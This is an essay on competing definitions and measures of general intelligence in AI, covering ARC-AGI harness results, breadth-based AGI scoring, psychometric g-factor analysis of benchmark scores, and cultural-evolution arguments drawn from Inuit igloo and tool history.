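Progress on ARC-AGI-1 was slow at first. The best entry in a 2020 competition solved about a fifth of the private puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2*, the paper that introduced the second version, reports that the record was still around 34% in early 2024, even though developers had by then scaled up language models by a factor of more than 10,000. At the end of 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 87.5%.

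On ARC-AGI-2, however, o3 reportedly scored 3.0% in May 2025. The comparison with its earlier score is rough, because that score came from an exceptionally expensive run. Still, people find the two versions similar in kind, and a system that had learned to solve such puzzles in general should not have scored so much lower on the second. ARC Prize reports that the best entry in the 2025 public competition reached 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. Commercial models also made substantial progress that year.

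Scores on ARC-AGI-3 started even lower. When the foundation previewed it in July 2025, Kamradt said no AI system had beaten a single level in internal testing. A year later, scores were climbing quickly. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness.

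A harness is the software around a model, which controls what the model can remember and which tools it can use. The foundation's Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes that it chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations so that earlier work remains available. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for different amounts of reasoning:

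| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Memory made a bigger difference than reasoning effort. Astra did far better with its effort set to "none" and its earlier work preserved than at maximum effort with only its own notes. OpenAI had found something similar with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could retain its reasoning and compress its history.

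The better harness for measuring learning depends on the comparison. The Standard harness treats every company's model alike, so Astra's 62.7% should be compared with Sol's 7.8%. For a comparison with people, the Provider Adapter seems at least as fair, because human players don't forget their reasoning after every move. ARC Prize holds that a future AGI should be able to solve the games even with the Standard harness. A critic of Astra could add that deciding what to remember is part of learning, and that Astra is worse at this than its higher score suggests.

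The foundation watched about 500 members of the public play the games and, for each level, took the median number of actions among those who finished. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It also wrote itself notes in a compact shorthand, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. This looks much more like working out a game's rules than trying buttons at random.

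### Why ARC Prize does not call this AGI

The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra has met the efficiency part on one family of games, but the definition also requires "any skill". ARC Prize points out that the games are narrow in scope. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, and each level has a fixed goal. In igloo building, however, two blocks from the same drift can differ in strength, and a builder may not find out that the wall's lean was wrong until several courses later.

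Kamradt says in a statement in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* that the model effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, says there is not yet enough evidence to call it AGI. These statements are compatible, since a model can match humans on one test without matching them on everything.

When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Its plans for harder tests are consistent with that, though a sceptic might suspect it of moving the goalposts. In 2025 Kamradt offered a second definition, by which AGI arrives when nobody can come up with problems that humans can solve and AI cannot. Producing such a problem would show that AGI has not arrived, but failing to find one might only mean that nobody has looked hard enough.

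### Learning or massive trial and error?

Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, accept Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence but deny that ARC-AGI-1 measures intelligence. They argue that each rule in ARC-AGI-1 combines a small number of known operations, such as mirroring or recolouring. A solver can check a proposed rule against the example pairs before submitting an answer. A system with enough computing power can therefore try a vast number of combinations until one fits, and they believe that o3 did essentially this.

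Most physical problems can't be solved by making thousands of attempts and keeping one that works. A person who presses the wrong buttons on a coffee machine spoils the drink, and a driver who makes a mistake may crash. A robot could rehearse in a simulation, but only if its designers already knew enough about the situation to simulate it. An igloo builder can't put up 10,000 domes and keep the one that stands, and rehearsing on a computer requires a good model of how wind-packed snow breaks under a drill.

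To support their account of o3, Pfister and Jud estimate that the 87.5% run used about $346,000 of computing, or $3,460 per puzzle, and quote Chollet's description of o3 as searching through an enormous number of possible programs. This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't directly show how o3 found its answers. A run at about $20 per puzzle had already scored 75.7%. The more expensive run cost roughly 170 times as much and scored 12 points higher, so most of the score did not depend on search on that scale.

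The objection does expose a gap in Chollet's formula, which counts information but not computation. A system that tries a billion rules on three examples has had very little experience, so it can look like an efficient learner. Chollet mentions efficiency in computing, time and energy as measures that researchers could add.

ARC-AGI-3 addresses part of the objection. A wrong move in one of its games uses up an action, and the player has to discover which objects and operations matter. Pfister and Jud regard this step, finding a useful way to represent the problem, as the harder part of problem solving, and ARC-AGI-1 did not require it. Astra did it in fewer moves than most people. It may still have considered many possibilities between moves, but people can do that too.

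Pfister and Jud also propose a broader test that would put a system in ten unfamiliar simulated worlds, never the same one twice. In one world it would have to learn to control a robot on Mars and build a shelter for astronauts, a task similar to building the igloo. Other worlds might have four spatial dimensions or different laws of physics. This proposal conflicts with the view of Chollet, who thinks the range of tasks humans care about is the only one that anyone can meaningfully assess. The test would be harder to prepare for, but a person might fail much of it. It is also unclear why skill in four dimensions should count towards the kind of intelligence that people want to identify on Earth.

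### Games that nobody has practised

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues argued in early 2026 that AI systems learn new games badly. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes their claim that when a language model plays a game it hasn't seen before, "the result is almost certain failure". The article describes a game-playing system that may need four million keyboard interactions, or about 37 hours of play, to finish a game. The average person usually works out even unfamiliar mechanics in under ten hours.

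The claim that language models face "almost certain failure" on unseen games is no longer true as a general statement. Within months of the claim, Astra had completed almost all of ARC-AGI-3's private games with the Provider Adapter, and it still scored 62.7% with the Standard harness.

Togelius and his colleagues set a harder challenge than ARC-AGI-3, though. They want one system to win the top 100 games on the Steam or iOS stores, with no previous training on them and no more playing time than a human would need. Many commercial games are far larger than a small turn-based puzzle, and some have no obvious way to win. Astra's scores don't show whether it could meet this challenge.

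The comparison in hours also leaves out what players learned before the game. Popular Science attributes much of the human advantage to years of experience with objects and other people, which players bring to every new game. Humans look like very fast learners if we count only the time spent playing, but much slower if we count from birth. Similarly, a language model may need few moves in a game, but it has already trained on an enormous amount of text, possibly including material that closely resembles the test. Chollet's formula would resolve this by counting everything, but nobody can calculate it for humans or language models.

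### A small program with a respectable score

Case and Danger tested how well a program could do on ARC-AGI-2 without a neural network, the technology behind language models. Their program, AlexNot, looks for the shortest set of instructions that reproduces the example grids. It generates many candidate programs, varies the promising ones and uses hand-written pattern detectors to guide the search. It scored 13.33% on the public evaluation puzzles. Each puzzle took about 30 seconds on an ordinary processor and cost $0.000035. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 competition, AlexNot scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard.

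Case and Danger compare AlexNot's 13.33% on the public puzzles with the top three scores on the private puzzles in 2025. This comparison favors AlexNot, because anyone can study the public puzzles while writing a program. Even so, the result poses a problem for the idea that general intelligence is nothing more than efficient learning. AlexNot uses only a handful of examples and almost no computing, and its built-in knowledge is the kind Chollet says a general system should have. On these puzzles it seems to learn efficiently, though it solves few of them.

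Case and Danger say that AlexNot shows "non-trivial fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to solve unfamiliar problems. They also built a second version that recovers equations from measurements in physics, biology and business. But nobody has shown that either version could learn a language, plan a route to the shops or build an igloo. Chollet's formula can account for this because it averages over a chosen set of tasks, and AlexNot would do badly on a wide set. The score therefore depends heavily on which tasks are chosen, so a researcher who wants to call a system general has to say how wide the set must be. Someone who scores a system across many separate abilities must similarly decide which abilities to include.

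## The case that general intelligence is breadth across many abilities

AlexNot solves some unfamiliar puzzles with few resources but would be useless for almost anything else. One explanation of why it isn't generally intelligent is that it has too few abilities. On this view, a generally intelligent system has most of the abilities that people have, at roughly human level, and researchers test for each ability separately. How the system acquired them doesn't matter, so a skill that a model learned from an enormous amount of text counts fully, although it wouldn't under Chollet's measure.

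A system can't pass a test of breadth with a single feat, just as a pupil who has to pass ten subjects can't do it with one brilliant essay. Building an igloo with a drill is at most one answer in one subject. A single failure can matter more than a single success, because even an excellent igloo doesn't make up for an ability the system lacks.

### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turns this view into a percentage score. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists developed over about a century by giving people many different tests and grouping the tests whose scores rose and fell together. The theory has broad abilities, such as memory and reasoning, and many narrow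 ones beneath them. Most of the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow it.

The definition uses ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total, and divides each 10% among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, gives 4 points for induction, 2 each for deduction and for understanding what other people believe, and 1 each for planning and adaptation. An evaluator tests the system on each item, awards the points and adds them up. A system that scores 100% is an AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

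| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-4 scored zero on reasoning, memory storage, vision and hearing. GPT-5 scored zero only on memory storage, which means keeping new information from recent experience, such as the name of someone the user introduced yesterday. But it also scored zero on parts of some other abilities. It got 0 of 4 points for avoiding made-up facts and 0 of 2 for visual reasoning, which includes mentally rotating shapes and judging which path a zipper should take around a suitcase. It also got 0 of 1 for adaptation, the ability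 to infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback.

The adaptation score may already be out of date, given how well GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games. But GPT-5 had 7 of the 10 points for reasoning, so perfect reasoning would add only 3 more. By this measure, most of the points still needed for AGI are for memory, perception and speed.

Igloo building is not on the list, so the feat would add nothing directly to a chatbot's score, but some of the abilities it involves are listed. Planning is worth 1 point, and thinking of several solutions to a practical problem is one of six kinds of fluency that share 6 points. If those six count equally, a chatbot that came up with the row of holes would show abilities worth about 2 points in 100. One good answer would not earn those points, because Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat success on particular examples as necessary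 but not sufficient.

### What a total can hide

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that adding up the points lets strength in one area make up for absence in another. A system could score 90% overall with zero for memory storage, which would leave it with something like amnesia. They compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, and they recommend publishing the whole profile beside the total.

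Adding the ten scores together doesn't fit the engine comparison well. Multiplying them and taking the tenth root would fit better, because a zero in any ability would make the overall score zero. But GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then both score zero, and the measure would show no progress between them. The paper also concedes that weighting the abilities equally is a choice, and two evaluators could grade the same system differently. A score of 57% is therefore much less exact than it looks, though no sensible weighting would remove the gap in memory.

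A system has a jagged profile when it is very strong at some tasks and weak at others that people find similar or easier. The philosopher Susan Schneider calls an extreme case "savant AI", which is superhuman in a few applications and far below people elsewhere. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes how she uses the concept to criticize the assumption that AI will move in a straight line from narrow ability to human-level generality and then to superintelligence. If she is right, an impressive feat doesn't show that the system has passed through the easier stages.

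Hendrycks and colleagues also describe "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to get around a weakness. A model with no lasting memory can reread a whole project for each question, and one that recalls facts unreliably can search for them. They think these workarounds give a "brittle illusion of general capability", because rereading takes a lot of computation and will not scale to weeks of experience. The harness that preserved and compressed Astra's earlier work in ARC-AGI-3 looks like a workaround of this kind.

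But using a drill to cut snow blocks because there is no saw is also a workaround, and people who value improvisation admire it for that reason. An AI that works around a missing ability could score poorly on a test of coverage and well on a test of improvisation. The disagreement matters in practice when the workaround fails under harder conditions, so an evaluator could learn more by making the project longer or switching off the search engine than by arguing about which ability produced the answer.

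### Whether hands count

Hendrycks and colleagues leave movement and touch out of this score because they want to measure the mind, not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". A robot that built the igloo and a chatbot that explained how to build it would get the same credit if they planned equally well.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), written at Google DeepMind, sets out a framework of ten faculties, including attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition, which is a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking. It places motor control and tool use under "generation", the ability to produce outputs. Because the framework separates carrying out an action from deciding on it, handling the drill would come under generation, while thinking to use it would come under problem solving and cognitive flexibility.

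To use the framework, evaluators would give a system several private tasks in different formats for each faculty, and give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. They would then report what percentage of the people the system beat on each faculty. The paper's profiles are of imaginary systems, so the framework is still only a proposed test.

An igloo task could make such a profile misleading. Most adults have never built an igloo, and many would fail if they tried. A robot that managed a small, lopsided dome might beat nearly everyone in the sample and still be far worse than Sakiagak. Its high percentile would reflect the rarity of the skill more than the quality of the robot's building, and it would still be only one of several tasks.

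### The Levels of AGI grid

The choice of comparison group also matters in "Levels of AGI", an older Google DeepMind framework that Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023. It grades a system on performance and generality. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarizes the performance levels, and *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) supplies some of the narrow examples.

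| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example, about 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a writing checker | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
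| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | | None |

Level 0 is for systems with no AI. In the general column, a system has to reach the required standard on most of a wide range of tasks, so a few superb results don't raise its level.

A robot that built better igloos with a drill than 99% of skilled builders could build with their own tools would be "Virtuoso Narrow AI", alongside AlphaGo. If it improved until it beat everyone, it would move down one row but stay in the narrow column, because it would need other abilities to reach the general one. The coverage view's main claim is that more skill at one task never makes up for a lack of other abilities, and the grid shows this more clearly than a percentage does.

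It is less clear how many tasks are enough. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's criticism that the grid treats generality as all or nothing. They propose five degrees instead. An agent at the fourth can operate across most of the domains in which people do cognitive work. On this scale, a system that could build igloos, repair boats and run a kitchen would count as somewhat general without having to qualify as an AGI.

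*From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines AGI as the "Competent" level, or roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks. It describes current models as already superhuman in many respects "but not yet general enough". However, the median human is a very different standard from the median skilled adult. An AI could match the median human at igloo building with almost no ability, but to match the median skilled adult it would have to build an igloo that someone can sleep in.

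### Counting only valuable work

OpenAI selects tasks by their economic value. Its charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. One advantage is that employers already have ways to judge whether work is good enough. The definition also includes the manual skills that Hendrycks and colleagues leave out, because a lot of valuable work is physical, unless it is restricted to work at a computer.

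Under this definition, the drilled igloo would add very little. Few people pay for igloos, and a builder who spent an extra two hours drilling would lose the contract to one with a saw. The drill makes the feat more impressive to watch but less valuable to a customer. The igloo might persuade someone to hire the robot, as evidence that it would cope when equipment breaks on a building site, but the repairs and the finished building would then be what counts.

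Hendrycks and colleagues keep AGI separate from economic value. They mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft have considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, and object that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. This objection works against a profit target but is weaker against OpenAI's charter, since an iPhone doesn't outperform people at most jobs. A better objection to the charter is that a system could fall short for reasons that have little to do with its intelligence, such as the price of robots, unreliable hardware or the law.

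Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, prefer not to use the term "AGI" for policy. They argue that abilities will arrive at different times, so there is no clear point at which AGI is reached, and that governments should watch for specific dangerous abilities, such as expert virology or sophisticated cyberattacks. AI systems might threaten national security and still not count as AGI "because they cannot fold clothes or drive cars". Breadth is the wrong measure for spotting such threats, since one narrow ability may be dangerous enough.

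### The claim that AGI is already here

In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that current AI already has human-level general intelligence. They start by defining general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. This requires both breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within those domains.

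They do not compute a score. They argue that people never use a decisive test on one another and instead infer intelligence from conversation, behaviour and problem solving as the evidence builds up. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California San Diego, describes their three tiers of evidence:

- The first tier is basic literacy and adequate conversation, about what the Turing Test requires. In a study at the university in March 2025, judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time.
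- The second is expert performance, including gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The third is revolutionary scientific discovery.

Chen and colleagues argue that the leading language models have reached the first two tiers. They don't require the third for general intelligence, because hardly any human reaches it. Building an igloo with a drill would be one more example of the practical reasoning in the second tier. It would support their case, but its absence would do little to weaken it.

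This conclusion looks incompatible with GPT-5's 57%, although both start from breadth. They differ mostly in how they treat gaps. Hendrycks and colleagues require every item on the list. Chen and colleagues point out that no person can do everything, and ask only that a model's gaps be no worse than the ones people forgive in each other. The lack of lasting memory is a hard case. In a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, David Duffy compares language models to patients with neurological deficits, including severe memory loss, and thinks a person with such deficits can still be generally intelligent. That is true of the patients, but most of them cannot hold a job or live alone, so a model with the same deficit would fail many of the tasks in the definition.

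Chen and colleagues also reject efficiency as a requirement. They say that two chess masters who reach the same level are equally good at chess, even if one took ten years and the other took one. Chollet would agree, but reply that he measures intelligence by how efficiently someone acquires skills, rather than by their skill at chess.

Chen and colleagues also dismiss the need for a body. They argue that people would call an alien intelligent even if they knew it only by radio, and that the physicist Stephen Hawking's disability in no way reduced his intelligence. Another reader, Daniel Story, answers that this is inconsistent, because the comment defines general intelligence by what humans can do but calls it bias to include the control of movement, which humans can also do. Chen and colleagues could point to the word "almost", but they would then be leaving out carpentry, surgery, cooking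 and igloo building, which is a lot of practical reasoning to exclude. Their argument is stronger if they claim only that models match people at work done in words and symbols.

### Feser's reply

The philosopher Edward Feser thinks the whole approach fails, however many tasks a system can do. *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (Feser, 2026) makes three complaints about the definition. It is circular if "cognitive" tasks are just the ones that require intelligence. It is too broad, because a mere imitation of intelligence would satisfy it, as pyrite satisfies a definition of gold as a yellow metal. And it lists things that intelligence makes possible, such as mathematics and science, without saying what intelligence is. Feser thinks intelligence consists of forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning logically from one to another.

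Feser also argues that nobody needs to weigh the evidence, because the design of computers already settles the matter. He compares AI to a stage magician, whose illusions may keep improving but can never become real magic because his methods are sleight of hand. An AI system, he argues, responds to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning, so more data and better algorithms can only improve the simulation.

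The charge of circularity is fair against the short definition, but less so against a written list such as Hendrycks's, which names its tasks without using the word "intelligence". The comparison with magic is weaker, because a magician only appears to saw an assistant in half, while a program that produces a valid proof has really proved something, and a robot's igloo really keeps out the wind. If general intelligence means coping with a wide range of problems, such successes are part of it. If it means grasping concepts, Feser is right that a list of successes doesn't settle whether a system has it. He would still need to show that a system that handles symbols by their form cannot grasp their meaning, which his critics dispute.

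Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, raises a related objection in the Daily Nous comments. An enormous look-up table could in principle contain a good answer to every typed question, yet nobody would call it intelligent. He accepts that the table would be too big to build, but argues that anyone who infers intelligence from good answers should consider everything known about where those answers came from. A person with no phone who solves a problem has probably thought about it, but the same answer from a machine built to produce such answers is weaker evidence. This objection doesn't depend on Feser's theory of concepts and applies equally to a finished igloo.

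### A general factor in benchmark scores

Psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean something a person's mental abilities have in common, rather than how many abilities the person has. In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed that a single factor, g, explained the pattern. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looks for the same pattern in language models, treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test.

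The method is principal component analysis. Krakauer first converts each score into z, the number of standard deviations by which the model is above or below the average on that benchmark, and calculates how strongly each pair of benchmarks correlates. The analysis then finds the set of weights v that makes a weighted sum of the scores vary as much as possible from model to model:

G(model) = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … + v_K z_K

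where K is the number of benchmarks. The strength of the general factor is the share of all the variation in scores that this one sum captures. If every pair of benchmarks had the same positive correlation r, the share would be

(1 + (K − 1)r) ÷ K.

With four unrelated benchmarks (r = 0), the share is 25%, so one number is little help in predicting a model's other scores. The share rises to 92.5% when r = 0.9, and a single number then nearly summarizes the model.

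Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. For the 19 models with results on five main benchmarks, the first factor captured 90% of the variation, compared with the usual 40% to 60% for people. Some of the 90% comes from progress over time, because newer models score higher on everything. After he removed the trend over time, the figure was 77%.

He also divided the models into periods, using four benchmarks that cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming:

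| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share captured by the general factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Adding a fifth benchmark, of PhD-level science questions, gives a similar fall between the second and third periods, from 92% to 77%. Krakauer's explanation is that companies at first built larger models with more data, which improved all the abilities together, but then began to specialize in reasoning, programming and the use of software tools, so the abilities improved less uniformly.

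The samples are very small, and the last row of the table rests on only four models, too few for a significance test. Those four models' scores suggest a second factor that separates deep reasoning from broad recall, but Krakauer does not claim to have confirmed it. The fall may also come from a ceiling effect. Average scores on the five benchmarks rose from 59% to 80% between the second and third periods, and as models approach the maximum on a test, the remaining differences between them are small and noisy, which can weaken correlations on its own. Krakauer discusses this effect as a problem for benchmarks, but his data can't fully separate it from specialization.

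Even a real decline would not mean that models were becoming narrower. The factor describes differences among models, so if every model scored 95% on every test, coverage would be excellent and the factor would vanish. The factor could also be very strong in a group of models that ranged from terrible at everything to mediocre at everything, even though no one would call any of them general. Correlation between abilities matters mainly for predicting a system's other abilities from one result.

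### Testing with or without tools

Krakauer also concludes that researchers should stop testing models without their tools. The benchmarks he analyses were meant to measure a model on its own, but newer models run code and search the web as they work. He compares testing them without those tools to judging a literate person who isn't allowed to write anything down. In his view, intelligence belongs to a mind and its tools together, and a pure general factor is no longer well defined once the tools can change.

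Burnell and colleagues also favour testing whole systems, for more practical reasons. Companies often don't disclose how the parts fit together, and a result for a bare model may not predict how the product behaves. They admit two drawbacks. A model's measured intelligence would depend on the harness around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. And when a system searches the internet for historical dates, the test no longer measures memory. As a minimum safeguard, they propose giving the people in the comparison group the same tools.

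That safeguard makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show which part of the system produced the result. Hendrycks and colleagues want to know which part did, so they treat search as something that can mask a bad memory. Someone deciding whether to use the system may not care. In the igloo example, a test of the whole system would rank a novice with the Icebox mould above a novice with a drill, because the mould would produce the better house. A test of the builder alone would have to give both novices the same tool or subtract each tool's contribution, which nobody has a way to measure.

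## The case that the know-how belongs to cultures and tools, not single minds

Anyone who discounts the tool's contribution to an igloo should also discount the teacher's. Sakiagak learned to build from his father, who presumably learned from someone else, and nobody knows who first built with inward-leaning snow blocks. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue in *The cultural niche* that humans are probably smarter than other animals, but no one is smart enough to work out alone how to live in even a single habitat. People manage because they learn from others, and each generation adds a little to what it passes on.

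Their opponents include the psychologists John Tooby, Leda Cosmides and Steven Pinker, who attribute human success to "improvisational intelligence". They argue that other animals have mental mechanisms suited to particular problems, whereas humans reason about cause and effect and devise tools on the spot. People then share their discoveries through culture with little effort. This view roughly applies the case for improvisation to prehistory, and the Arctic is a good place to test it.

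### What it takes to live in the Arctic

Boyd and colleagues ask readers to imagine being alone on a beach on King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, in November. Winter temperatures there average between −25 and −35 °C. A snow house would help, and those of the Central Inuit, who wintered on the sea ice, were much more elaborate than a simple dome. They dug a pit under the main room and entered through a long tunnel set lower than the room, with several low doors to keep the heat in. They lined the walls with skins, which kept the snow near freezing while the room could reach 10 to 20 °C.

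The heat came from a soapstone lamp that burned seal fat through a moss wick. To get the fat, a hunter had to find a seal's breathing hole, smell it to check that a seal still used it, and feel out the chamber below with a curved piece of antler. He then waited, sometimes for hours, for a bit of down over the hole to move. The techniques depend on one another. The lamp also melted ice for drinking water, so a castaway who invented the igloo but not the lamp would have nothing to drink.

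The bow may be the hardest of these tools to invent. The Central Inuit had no springy wood such as yew, only driftwood, horn and antler, which withstand compression better than tension. A bow's back stretches as it bends, so they lashed a web of sinew along it to take the strain. Snow has the same weakness, and the igloo's shape removes the tension. A person can copy a good bow or a good igloo without knowing this theory.

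### How a group can know more than its members

Boyd and colleagues argue that the ease of copying can't fully explain why culture works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that knowing the right way to hunt is worth 10 units of food and that working it out uses up 3, which leaves 7. Imitators skip that effort, so at first they do better and become more common. But they increasingly copy other imitators, and some of what they copy is out of date because the ice or the animals have changed. Once 30% of what they copy is useless, imitators average 7 as well, and the group is no better off than before anyone imitated.

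Culture therefore has to make new knowledge easier to produce, and one way it does so is by letting people tinker. Boyd and colleagues borrow a geometric argument from the biologist R. A. Fisher. Treat a bow's length, width and thickness as a point in space, and suppose that bows work better the closer they are to one best point. If a bow is at distance d from that point, and its maker changes it in a random direction by an amount r (no more than 2d), the chance of an improvement is

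½ × (1 − r/2d).

Suppose a bow's design consists of three measurements, and its maker changes them at random. A tiny change improves the bow almost half the time, but a change as large as the design's distance from the best one improves it only 25% of the time. With ten measurements, the 25% falls to about 6%. Adjusting a decent bow is much easier than designing one from nothing, and someone who inherits a decent bow can spend a lifetime adjusting it and hand on the result.

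People may improve a tool without understanding it. A hunter could copy the shape of his bow from the best bowyer in his community and the sinew lashing from the best hunter in the next, and end up with a better bow than anyone had before.

Boyd and colleagues also give a historical example, which is more mixed evidence for this view. When guns reached West Greenland, hunters found that their kayaks veered off course before they could aim. In 1824 a hunter named Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind his kayak, then fixed a wooden plate to the stern in imitation of a ship's rudder. The plate was noisy and its fastenings tended to fail. Younger hunters copied him anyway, made crude versions, and hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment. The hidden rudders worked, and people kept improving them for the next fifty years. Reimer was certainly improvising, but the change that made his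 idea succeed, putting the rudder underwater, was an accident.

### Franklin and Amundsen

European explorers have repeatedly been stranded in places where other people were living well. John Franklin's expedition left Britain in 1845 with two ships, a large library and three years' food. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, and the crew later tried to escape on foot. All 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. Inuit had raised their children in the same region for at least 700 years, according to Boyd's essay *Culture* for the Leakey Foundation.

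Starting in 1903, the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island. He sought out the Netsilik Inuit who lived there, and they taught him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds. His crew survived and completed the first voyage through the Northwest Passage. According to *The Changing Landscape of Arctic Traditional Food* (Lougheed, 2010), Amundsen also credited his success at the South Pole in 1911 to what he had learned from Inuit.

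The comparison is imperfect. Amundsen had a crew of six, and the Netsilik lived in small groups. Lead from tinned food may have weakened Franklin's men. Boyd and colleagues call the Central Inuit's habitat unproductive even by Arctic standards, but then describe the island as rich in animals. If the first description is closer to the truth, 129 men might have starved there however well they hunted. Even so, Amundsen learned from two winters of lessons many of the skills that Franklin's crew needed and had not acquired in two years of trying to survive.

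### What the Polar Inuit lost

The second case compares Inuit with their own ancestors instead of with Europeans. By the 1850s, the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland, also called the Inughuit, no longer had the kayaks and bows their ancestors had. They also lacked the leister, a three-pronged fish spear, and their snow houses did not have the long entrance that saves heat. Boyd and colleagues report that an epidemic in the 1820s apparently killed the older people who knew how to make these things, and that custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. The group did not recover these skills until about 1862, when Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them.

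The epidemic can't explain the loss of the kayak, because older records show that the kayak was already gone. Ross (1819), in *A Voyage of Discovery*, reports that the Polar Inuit he met in 1818 had no knowledge of canoes. Hastrup, Mosbech and Grønnow (2018), in *Introducing the North Water*, add that bows and leisters had also disappeared by the time Europeans reached the group. Hastrup, Andersen and colleagues (2018), in *Life around the North Water ecosystem*, place the end of kayak building and open-water hunting well before the 19th century, after the population had shrunk and become isolated. They also date the migrants' arrival to 1864. *Living in an oasis* puts it in the early 1860s and reports that the migrants' leader, Qillarsuaq, had fled north after committing a second murder.

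The earlier date means that the Polar Inuit went without kayaks for longer than Boyd and colleagues thought, which helps their argument. A possible shortage of materials weakens it. Ross attributed the absence of canoes to a complete lack of wood and a short season of open water. If people had nothing to build a kayak from, decades without one are little evidence of what they could have invented. Foreign ships later brought wood, and some was available by the 1860s, but it was still the migrants who taught people to make kayaks from it.

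The snow-house entrance is better evidence because it needs only snow. In 1903 one of the migrants told the explorer Knud Rasmussen that they had shown the Polar Inuit how to build snow huts with long tunnels and an entrance from below. But the people Ross met told him they lived in stone houses, which they entered through a long, narrow, nearly underground passage. They apparently knew the principle but didn't apply it to snow. They may have missed an improvement that looks obvious afterwards, or they may have used snow huts only for short stops, when a tunnel wasn't worth digging.

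Boyd and colleagues also note that the population grew after the tools returned. Visitors counted 140 people in the 1850s and about 100 in the early 1860s, and there were some 250 by around 1910. However, foreign diseases probably caused part of the earlier fall, and the Polar Inuit also had rifles by 1910. The case still supports the claim that a small, isolated group can go without useful techniques for generations, although its members are as intelligent as their ancestors.

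### How much of the igloo is the builder's

If this is right, building an igloo is mostly evidence that someone taught the builder, and an AI system's description of how to build one is mostly evidence that its developers trained it on that teaching. This doesn't count against either of them, but only what they added is evidence of their own intelligence. In the drill example, they may have added very little, since quarry workers invented the technique of drilling a row of holes and hardly any builder could make a drill.

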